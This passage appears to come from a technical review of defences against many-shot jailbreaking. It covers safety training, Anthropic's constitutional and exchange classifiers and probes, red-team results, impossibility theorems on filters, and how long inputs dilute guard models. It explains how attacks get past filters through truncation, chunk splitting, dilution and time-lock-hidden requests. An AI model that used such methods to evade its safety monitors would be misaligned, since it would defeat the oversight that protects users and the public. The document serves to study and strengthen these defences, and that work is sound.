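Ackerman and Panickssery say their results run counter to those of Anil and colleagues. The results on role tags probably differ because the two groups tested different models. Unfamiliar tags did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0, which learned to interpret them within a few exchanges. Llama-3.1-8B is much less capable, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it resisted the attack partly because it could not follow a conversation with unfamiliar tags. If so, stripping role tags should help less as models improve.

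The disagreement about training is harder to explain. It probably doesn't come from the slight difference in the quantities the two teams fitted. Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over the tokens in an answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery took the average per token. For answers of the same length L, the sum is L times the average, so on a logarithmic scale the curve moves up by log L and its slope stays the same. Varying lengths would disturb this somewhat, because long answers count for more in a sum, but hardly enough to flatten a steady slope.

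Ackerman and Panickssery used far less training data than Anil and colleagues. Even if each of Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 examples had filled 8,192 tokens, the total would have been 33 million, about 3% of what Anil and colleagues used in their longest supervised run.

The length of the attacks is a more promising explanation for the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on three times as many, so their results show whether the resistance extends to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on 48, so their flat lines are for prompts no longer than those used in training. But length can't fully explain the difference, because Anil and colleagues saw an unchanged exponent across a curve that included prompts of fewer than ten demonstrations, which their training had covered.

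Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented role tags, reporting that without those examples the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. This may be because a model that has seen only standard tags can learn a narrow rule about one layout, while a model that has seen many layouts has to attend to what the fake assistant is doing. They did not repeat the experiment on a large model. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful demonstrations, so a result from a model with 8 billion parameters may not carry over.

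The results are compatible. Anil and colleagues showed that two particular ways of training on short attacks do not change the exponent, and Ackerman and Panickssery showed that training on longer and more varied attacks can flatten the curve of a small model, at least within the lengths it was trained on. The flattening could come from a lower exponent or a higher K, either of which would help a defender. Ackerman and Panickssery's straight lines can't show which, because the two look alike over a range as short as 48 demonstrations.

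Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the attack might become effective again beyond 48 demonstrations. They think this unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds. That is weak evidence, since those models had not trained on attacks of a limited length and so had no boundary beyond which learned resistance might fail. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest training on longer attacks, which should work if the length of the training prompts is what matters, but would take much more compute. Four thousand prompts that each filled a million-token window would total four billion tokens, over a hundred times the most that their own training set could have held.

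### Newer models

When Anthropic published the attack in April 2024, it had already warned other developers and put mitigations on its own systems. Models have since become harder to attack with a few harmful examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that a handful of such examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although other framings sometimes did. But a handful of examples is a very weak version of the attack. Even against Claude 2.0, eight demonstrations hardly ever succeeded on the misuse questions, while 205 often did. To show that a current model resists many-shot jailbreaking, a developer would have to report success rates at hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, up to the full length of the context window.

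### What the training must leave intact

A model trained to ignore every example in its prompt would resist many-shot jailbreaking, but it would be useless for jobs such as sorting complaints by following examples. Tests of this training therefore have to include harmless tasks that the model can do only by learning from its prompt.

Anil and colleagues found that after enough supervised training on attacks, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, and the exponent for them went to zero. They think the model had already learned what the harmless answers looked like, so the examples had nothing left to add, rather than that it had lost in-context learning. This is plausible, because the test answers resembled the training answers. But the same resemblance means the result can't show whether the model could still learn something new from its prompt.

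Ackerman and Panickssery used a task that the model could not do from general knowledge. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 "evens" and "odds", and no instruction explained the rule. The untrained model did better as the number of examples rose, up to a point, and the trained model's results were essentially identical to the untrained model's with anywhere from 1 to 64 examples. This is good evidence that the training had not destroyed in-context learning, though the number sequences in the training set may have helped to preserve this skill. The evidence would be more convincing if the test had also used hundreds of examples of an unrelated task, such as sorting complaints, because the defence has to work on long prompts.

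Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the trained model on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and about as many of the harmful ones. On a standard test of conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original scored 7.85, a difference within the margin of error.

The training did change the model's replies in long harmless conversations. Comparing the two models' replies to real users' conversations, the judges preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists, probably because it had picked up the style of the ordinary conversations in its training set. When replies were rated one at a time, the trained model's were not significantly less appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training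 on more harmless conversations, and more varied ones, would fix the problem.

Harmless tasks that involve harmful text are harder to handle. A team that moderates a forum might paste in 300 abusive messages, each followed by the assistant's label for the kind of abuse, and then ask for a label on message 301. This prompt resembles an attack because it contains hundreds of offensive messages and an assistant that complies every time. But the assistant is behaving correctly, and the model needs to learn from the examples to apply the team's labels correctly. A training set that pairs long runs of harmful text only with refusals could teach the model to refuse this task, so a developer should include prompts like the moderators' in both the training data and the tests.

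## Choosing what a filter reads and when it blocks

A filter also has to distinguish the forum moderators' prompt from an attack. How well it does this depends on the written policy that defines harm, its training data, the text it reads, when it decides, its size, and the score at which it blocks.

Two papers from Anthropic tested most of these choices. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter to read prompts and another to read answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. They later added a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of text. Both papers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would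 need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful.

### Policy and training data

Sharma and colleagues' written policy, which they call a constitution, lists harmful and harmless topics in plain language. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless. The filter is meant to catch only the listed harms, so it should ignore a plan for a bank robbery or a many-shot attack that gets a model to insult people. A developer who notices a gap can add a topic, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

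Training on examples from the harmless list helps prevent false alarms. It also improved robustness by over 40%, probably because developers set the blocking threshold according to how many harmless requests they are willing to block. If a filter confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold until the school questions pass, which also lets some attacks through.

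To produce training data, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers for the topics in the policy. They then translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them using known jailbreak techniques. Filters trained on more data caught more attacks, and including more of these variations generally helped too. But many of the attacks that an automated system invented failed to draw out a relevant answer, and training on these failed attacks made the filters worse.

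A filter trained this way can catch variations on its training examples but may miss attacks with a layout or length that the examples don't cover. When Sharma and colleagues compared filters of different sizes, they left out training examples longer than 100,000 tokens, so the training data included no prompts long enough to fill a modern context window. As with safety training, the harmless examples should include prompts like the moderators'.

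Filters built from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, did better than filters built from a safety-trained assistant. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the assistant still applied the definition of harm it had learned in safety training. For example, it might treat all discussion of explosives as harmful when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

### Prompt, answer or exchange

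A prompt filter can stop an attack before the model writes anything, and it is the only one of the original two filters that reads the demonstrations. However, it has to judge a request without knowing how the model will respond. It would also process about 97% of the tokens the two filters read, based on a sample of 1,000 requests to Claude.ai in which the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607.

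An answer filter reads only the model's answer, however many demonstrations the attacker supplies, so a long prompt can't directly influence the filter or hide harmful content from it. Sharma and colleagues accordingly list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that their answer filter mitigates. An answer filter can miss harmful content that the model has disguised, and they trained their prompt filter to block attempts to set up such a disguise.

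The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it, measured on a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme in which outsiders had tried to break the system for money. Adding the prompt filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the filters reduced the rate far more than safety training did. The starting rate was probably low because many participants had reworded the questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave a harmful answer.

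Cunningham and colleagues later found that separate filters for the prompt and the answer missed some harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Their exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it. It stores its work on the earlier text so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for each batch. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate filters because a larger model now had to read the answers.

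The exchange classifier reads all the demonstrations or filler along with the answer, which is a drawback against context flooding that the answer filter doesn't have. Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone for simplicity, but they note that a developer could run an answer-only filter beside it. An operator who accepts very long prompts has a good reason to use both.

### Before, during or after the answer

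A filter that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but it delays the answer for the user. Chat applications normally show text as the model produces it, so Sharma and colleagues built their answer filter to decide at every token whether to block. The filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful from the text so far, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold.

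The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score is enough to block the rest. To reflect this in training, Sharma and colleagues used the highest score so far as the filter's prediction:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ))

Here zₛ is the filter's raw score, or logit, at token s, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Training on the maximum alone is unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with each token's own score and gradually shifted to the maximum. A filter that classifies text by predicting the next word was more accurate. They used that design for prompts, but accepted lower accuracy on answers to keep the token-by-token scores simple.

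A filter that decides during the answer can also block it too late. The combined system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 cases the text that the user would have seen before the cut was already harmful. A test that checks only whether the filter eventually fires would count all 117 as successes. Software bugs can have the same effect. During the red-teaming programme, a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had fired made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

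### Size and threshold

Sharma and colleagues trained filters from models of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. Larger prompt filters also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, and larger filters generally flagged fewer hard but harmless questions. Small filters apparently have trouble distinguishing advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. One built from Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

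Average refusal rates can hide this problem, because few users ask about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. A developer whose customers are chemists should therefore measure false positives on chemists' questions.

The threshold determines how many of these mistakes users experience. For the prototype that red-teamers attacked, Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness, and the filters refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. For the later version, they set limits on false positives, including at most half a percentage point more refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. They chose them using their own collection of jailbreaks, so the reported success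 rates may be slightly optimistic.

### What the 2025 tests show about many-shot attacks

The claim that the filters withstood over 3,000 hours of attack comes from red-teaming of the prototype, and uses the low end of an estimate of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. About 183 people actively took part, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the methods they reported got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though some got more than six answered.

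Some of that robustness must have come from the 44% refusal rate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar pair of filters with thresholds that refused only 0.1% of WildChat, red-teamers found four methods that got every question answered with at least half the detail. The two programmes used different questions and rewards, but the result is a reason not to assume that the later version, which refused fewer requests, was as secure as the prototype.

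Sharma and colleagues tested their later version automatically, using synthetic attacks based on ten questions about chemical weapons. The filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, the fall that Kumari reports. The held-out part of the test contained 5,681 attacks using techniques absent from the filters' training data, so the result reflects more than memorised examples. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, a net increase of only 19, and the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

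The tests included many-shot jailbreaking, but they don't show how well the filters blocked it. Sharma and colleagues used the paper by Anil and colleagues as a source of techniques for the synthetic attacks, and some red-teamers tried prompts with a few demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues give no separate success rate for many-shot attacks and no results by prompt length, but they report that none of the successful red-team attacks used the method. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because participants found it easier to collect points from the grading system with vague or very long answers than to defeat the filters.

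### How much the exchange classifier improved

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four successive systems. They counted a serious failure whenever someone found a method that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table lists compute relative to the old pair of filters, which is set at 100, and converts refusal rates to refusals per 10 million exchanges.

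| System | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Relative cost | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 3,600 |
| Probe with text filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 5,000 |

The exchange classifier failed about half as often per query as the old pair, but with only two failures, this is weak evidence of a real improvement. At the old rate, we would expect 4.2 failures in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate raises that probability to about one in four.

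Pooling the three systems that read whole exchanges gives better evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old pair, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in twenty. This calculation is rough, because it treats the queries as independent and the campaigns as equally hard. Red-teamers in the two later campaigns had sample questions, marking schemes and larger rewards, which should have made failures more likely. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

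The exchange classifier also took longer to break. The four methods that got every question answered against the old pair took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own accounts, while the only such method against the exchange classifier took 100. Nobody in the reward programme found one against the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A reward programme's failure to find an attack therefore doesn't show that none exists.

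### Screening cheaply with a cascade

A cascade reduces cost by running a cheap filter on all exchanges and an expensive one only on those that look suspicious. The cheap filter can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

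1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. Passing on fewer exchanges would save little, since the cost could never fall below 0.33. Further savings have to come from a cheaper first stage.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage filter would have cut compute by a factor of three by itself, so the cascade accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

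The saving adds another way to fail, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets.

### Probes

A probe is a much cheaper first stage because it uses work that the main model has already done. At each token, it multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

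zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and zₜ is the logit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Scores from single tokens are noisy, and one spike would be enough to block an answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged each logit with the 15 before it, which they call logit smoothing:

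z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −4 and the last has a logit of 6. Alone, the last token would give a probability of harm above 99%. The average logit is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3%, so the answer continues. Harmful text that keeps scoring high still raises the average. Windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that requires storing only one number.

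Another problem is that training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit, so a position with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty if harm follows, but the penalty is large if it confidently predicts harm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and the combination worked best.

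They tested the probe on about 7,000 red-team exchanges about weapons, with every filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did better than the small text filter from the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the larger one from its second. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the larger text filter worked substantially better than either alone, while combining the two text filters brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues explain this by comparing how the classifiers ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The larger text filter's ranking differed more from the probe's than from the smaller text filter's, so the probe was more likely to catch attacks that the larger filter missed, and vice versa. They chose the weights for each combination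 using the test data, which can inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well.

The classifiers probably make different errors because they read different things. A text filter has only the text of an exchange to classify, and two filters trained on the same examples may misclassify the same passages. The probe reads the main model's internal activations, which may represent a meaning that a smaller filter doesn't detect. This also ties the probe to one model. A developer who changes the model's weights has to test the probe again and may need to retrain it, and a customer who can only send text to someone else's model can't use a probe.

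Harmful demonstrations change the activations that a probe reads, so many-shot attacks could either trigger the probe or mislead it. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so their probe results don't show which happens in longer attacks. That limit fits only about 60 demonstrations of the length that Anil and colleagues used on Claude 2.0, too few for many of their attacks to succeed.

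### The system Anthropic tested on live traffic

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a text filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text filter

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 in shadow mode, where the filters record their decisions without blocking anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. It cost about 3.5% as much to run as the old pair of filters. If the old pair added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

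Over 10 million exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals, while the 0.38% from 2025 would mean 38,000. The probe did not cause this fall. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of exchanges, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The 2025 figure also came from a small sample and a different policy. The probe did clearly reduce compute, by a factor of eight compared with the cascade.

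Its effect on security is harder to judge. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no method that answered all eight questions. If the final system failed as often as the cascade, red-teamers would still find at most one failure in 198,000 queries almost half the time, so it may be no safer. But it is not obviously less safe, and it uses an eighth of the compute.

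### What a weaker filter cannot recognise

A filter has to interpret a text to judge it, and a small filter can interpret less than the large model it protects. If the model can process Welsh and the filter can't, the filter can't distinguish a recipe in Welsh from a request for a weapon. The filter can block any text it can't interpret, as Sharma and colleagues instructed their prompt filter to do with unintelligible conversations, but then Welsh speakers can't use the model in Welsh.

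Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish from innocent ones. Blocking every prompt the filter can't decode doesn't solve this, because these prompts give no sign that they contain anything to decode.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the value of

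r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r again and again, t times, and using more computers doesn't help because each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a short cut. Ball and colleagues choose t so that the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't. They then show that a prompt can carry a request locked in such a puzzle while looking to the filter like any other innocent text.

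The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights when it runs. Its most restrictive condition is that somebody must have built the model to find the puzzle, solve it and obey the hidden request. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but no one has shown that any commercial model is one.

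Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a programme on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't indicate how often a practical filter will fail.

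Giving the filter more computing time doesn't always help. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail. These results require a model that cooperates with attackers, so they matter most to someone who doesn't trust the model's developer. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a similar limit.

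Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there could be a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's safe answers. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the text, as it might be in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that case, so an answer filter can still catch them when the prompt filter has missed the request.

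Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's architecture and weights can't make it safe. Their theorem about filters that run faster than the model doesn't rule out a filter as capable as the model. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, using the same Claude model for the filters and the system they guarded. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model. One reason is that labelling text is a different job from writing it, and a cascade can run a compute-heavy filter on only a small share of traffic. The theorems also don't cover probes, because probes read the model's activations, although this doesn't prove that probes work.

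Many-shot jailbreaking usually uses demonstrations in ordinary language, which a small filter can read. It doesn't depend on hidden puzzles, so these theorems don't rule out a filter that catches it. But the filter has to read the whole prompt and stay accurate over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

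## Keeping a filter reliable on very long inputs

A long input can defeat a filter in three ways. The filter may read less of the text than the model does. It may read everything, but in separate pieces that each look harmless. Or it may read the whole text at once and still miss a harmful passage because so much harmless text surrounds it, an effect called dilution. An operator can discover the first two problems by checking how the filter handles long inputs. Dilution is harder to discover because the filter still returns an ordinary verdict.

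### Text the filter never reads

Many filters are small models with short context windows. The jailbreak detector described in Meta's *Prompt Guard* reads 512 tokens, which is enough for roughly two demonstrations and about 0.05% of a million-token prompt. Some systems truncate longer prompts, but Meta recommends splitting them into segments and scanning the segments in parallel.

A filter should at least report when it has not read everything. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* from July 2025 put the limit of its jailbreak filter at 10,000 tokens, while another page of the documentation gives 65,536. If a prompt exceeds the limit and the filter finds nothing, Google Cloud returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match". This helps only if the operator's software handles "skipped" separately, because an application that blocks only matches will let the partly read prompt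 through.

Truncation can also go unnoticed in testing. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a filter with one component that reads only the first 256 tokens. On moderation prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this component still separated harmful from harmless text fairly well, because the harmful prompts in that test were harmful throughout. In a second test, the filter had to check an answer against the document before it, and the limit cut off the answer in every long input. Testers should therefore put the harmful text at the end of some long prompts, where the real request in a many-shot attack normally is.

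When the text is split, the filter reads all of it but never all at once. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that filters with a shorter context window than the model, including those that read in pieces, can miss harm that the model can recognise. Overlapping the pieces helps when a boundary splits a sentence, but not when the harm depends on passages that are far apart. In that case, the operator has to rely on a filter that reads the model's answer. Many-shot jailbreaking usually doesn't depend on this weakness, because each demonstration is a complete question and answer that fits in one piece.

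### Filters that read everything

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 filters (13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode) on texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. They took short texts that earlier test sets had labelled safe or unsafe and placed each one in text from Wikipedia, at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. The Wikipedia text was harmless, so the correct verdict stayed the same. The 30,400 test inputs included both prompts and answers.

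From the shortest to the longest inputs, unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points on average. Safe recall, the share of harmless inputs that a filter lets through, changed by only about one point. Most filters therefore became more likely to call any long text safe. The size of the loss varied enormously:

| Filter | Unsafe recall at 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Safe recall, 250 → 32,000 |
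|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 84% → 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92% → 98% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 67% → 78% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81% → 80% |

Llama Guard 3 always gave a readable verdict, though increasingly it was "safe", whereas about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at 32,000 words were not verdicts. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, which is why WildGuard's safe recall fell too. An English input of that length comes to more than 40,000 tokens, which exceeds the window of about 32,000 tokens in the Mistral model WildGuard is built on. But WildGuard's unsafe recall had already collapsed at 4,000 words, well within the window.

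GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points. It is the largest filter, with 20 billion parameters, and its base model can reason before answering, but neither size nor reasoning alone seems to be enough to prevent a large drop. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and fell from 56% to 7%, while two other filters that write out their reasoning lost 44 and 63 points. Training clearly matters, because four filters built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught from 17% to 63% of unsafe texts at 4,000 words. PolyGuard's recall was good partly because it flagged many texts whether or not they were safe, including a third of the harmless texts at 250 words.

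Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six filters with filler other than Wikipedia, and unsafe recall still fell, by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found that three general-purpose models, when asked to list the harmful sentences in a text, also missed more of them as the number of harmless sentences grew.

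The position of the harmful text also mattered. In prompts of 16,000 words, unsafe recall was 31 points higher when the harmful text was at the beginning or end than when it was further in. That should help a filter catch a request at the end of a many-shot prompt, but at 32,000 words the filters caught only 31% of harmful texts at the end, down from 55% at 16,000.

Much shorter additions can also change a verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five filters 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages of the kind a search tool might add. The verdict changed in 11% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding ten caused few more, so the researchers doubt that length is the main cause. Their prompts used a standard template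 to separate the request from the documents, while Chen and colleagues placed harmful text directly in the filler, often in the middle. This may be why the two studies differ on how much length matters.

She and colleagues also tested the filters on the model's answers. When they added documents to the prompt but left the answer unchanged, the verdict on the answer changed in 8% of cases. Added documents could change an exchange classifier's verdict in the same way. A filter that reads only the answer avoids this problem, but a long answer can also dilute harmful text. In Chen and colleagues' tests on answers, unsafe recall fell from 84% when harmful text made up more than half of the total to 34% when it made up less than 0.5%. Models that write thousands of words of reasoning can easily produce long answers with only a little harmful text.

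### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes a text longer and also reduces the share of it that is harmful. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control that filled each text with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia articles. Unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% with the harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with the repeated harmful text.

By simple subtraction, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 lost points and dilution for 33. This split is only approximate, because each copy of the harmful passage gives the filter another chance to detect it. Length may therefore lower detection of a single passage by more than 18 points. But dilution must be a large part of the problem, since the filters detected harm far more often at the same length when more of the input was harmful.

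Ronchetti's results show one way length causes errors without dilution. The filter he tested compares a model's activations at the end of a prompt with its activations on 50 harmless and 50 harmful examples. He measured how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With short examples, the filter scored 0.74 on short moderation prompts but 0.55 on those of more than 1,000 tokens. Long examples raised the score on the long prompts to 0.72. Activations change with a prompt's length, whatever it contains, so short examples are a poor standard for judging long prompts. A developer can avoid this mistake by including long texts, both harmful and harmless, among the examples used to build or calibrate a filter.

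### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined the internals of six of the filters to see how dilution leads to a wrong verdict. Each is a language model that reads the text and predicts a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers measured how the filter divides its attention at the last position before that word. From the shortest to the longest texts, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. The share on the filler rose, while the share on the filter's own instructions fell only slightly in most of the six.

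This follows from the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose the harmful passage has h tokens and each gets r times the weight of a filler token. With F tokens of filler, the passage's share of attention is

share = h · r / (h · r + F)

Suppose a filter gives each token in a 100-token harmful passage 20 times as much attention as a filler token. The passage gets 91% of the attention when there are 200 tokens of filler, but under 5% when there are 40,000, because there are then 400 filler tokens for every harmful one.

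The final decision depends on two scores, one for each possible verdict. The difference between them is the margin:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A filter blocks a text when the margin is positive. As harmless filler increased, the margin on harmful texts shrank in all six filters and often became negative in several. When the filler was copies of the harmful text, attention to harmful content did not fall, and the margin stayed about the same or rose slightly in most of the filters.

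Attention, margin and recall could all decline together simply because each depends on length. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected for length statistically and found that attention still correlated with the margin (0.65), and the margin with unsafe recall (0.83). They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. For a stronger test, they changed what the filters could see. On texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six filters caught 48% of the harmful passages. That rose to 70% when they hid all the filler, but fell to 24% when they showed the filters an equal amount of filler without the harmful passage, so shortening the input helped only when the harmful passage was still there.

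A filter relies heavily on a small number of attention heads to find the harmful passage. Each layer of a language model has several heads, which compute attention separately and can therefore specialise. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Chen and colleagues then identified heads that gave a harmful token much more weight than a filler token at every input length. Most of these were in the middle and later layers. The general-purpose models from which the filters were built mostly used the same heads to attend to the passage, so filter training apparently strengthened an existing ability to find relevant text.

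When Chen and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the harmful passage by eight, unsafe recall rose by 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so the selected heads do contribute to the verdict. But hiding the filler raised unsafe recall by 22 points, so these heads can't be the whole explanation.

### Harmless filler and harmful demonstrations

Since the losses come mainly from dilution, a filter should catch a many-shot prompt full of harmful demonstrations more easily than one harmful request in a long harmless document. Chen and colleagues tested six filters on both kinds of prompt. Five of the six caught more of the many-shot prompts, averaging 86% against 63%, even though those prompts averaged 26,000 words and the ones with harmless filler averaged under 5,000.

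The sixth, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11% of the many-shot prompts, because 88% of its outputs were not readable verdicts. The demonstrations had disrupted the filter itself through in-context learning. An operator could stop these attacks by blocking a prompt whenever the filter fails to return a verdict. But with a filter like WildGuard, that rule would also block many long harmless documents.

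Filters can miss long prompts even when the text is harmful nearly throughout, as it is in many-shot prompts. Across six filters, average recall on these prompts fell from 93% for the shortest to 39% for the longest. YuFeng-XGuard is only one of the six, so it can account for at most 17 points of that fall, and other filters must have missed long prompts too.

The advantage of density also depends on the filter's policy. Suppose a filter covers only weapons. A prompt contains 500 demonstrations of an assistant insulting people, followed by a question about a weapon. The filter should treat every insult as harmless, so the demonstrations dilute the final question just as 500 paragraphs of Wikipedia would. The model may still learn to comply from them, since demonstrations on one topic can work for requests on another. The filter then has to find a single harmful request in a long text, or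 catch the model's answer.

### Checking in chunks

The simplest remedy for dilution is to divide the text into chunks, run the filter on each, and block the input if any chunk is unsafe. A harmful 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word text but 39% of a 256-word chunk.

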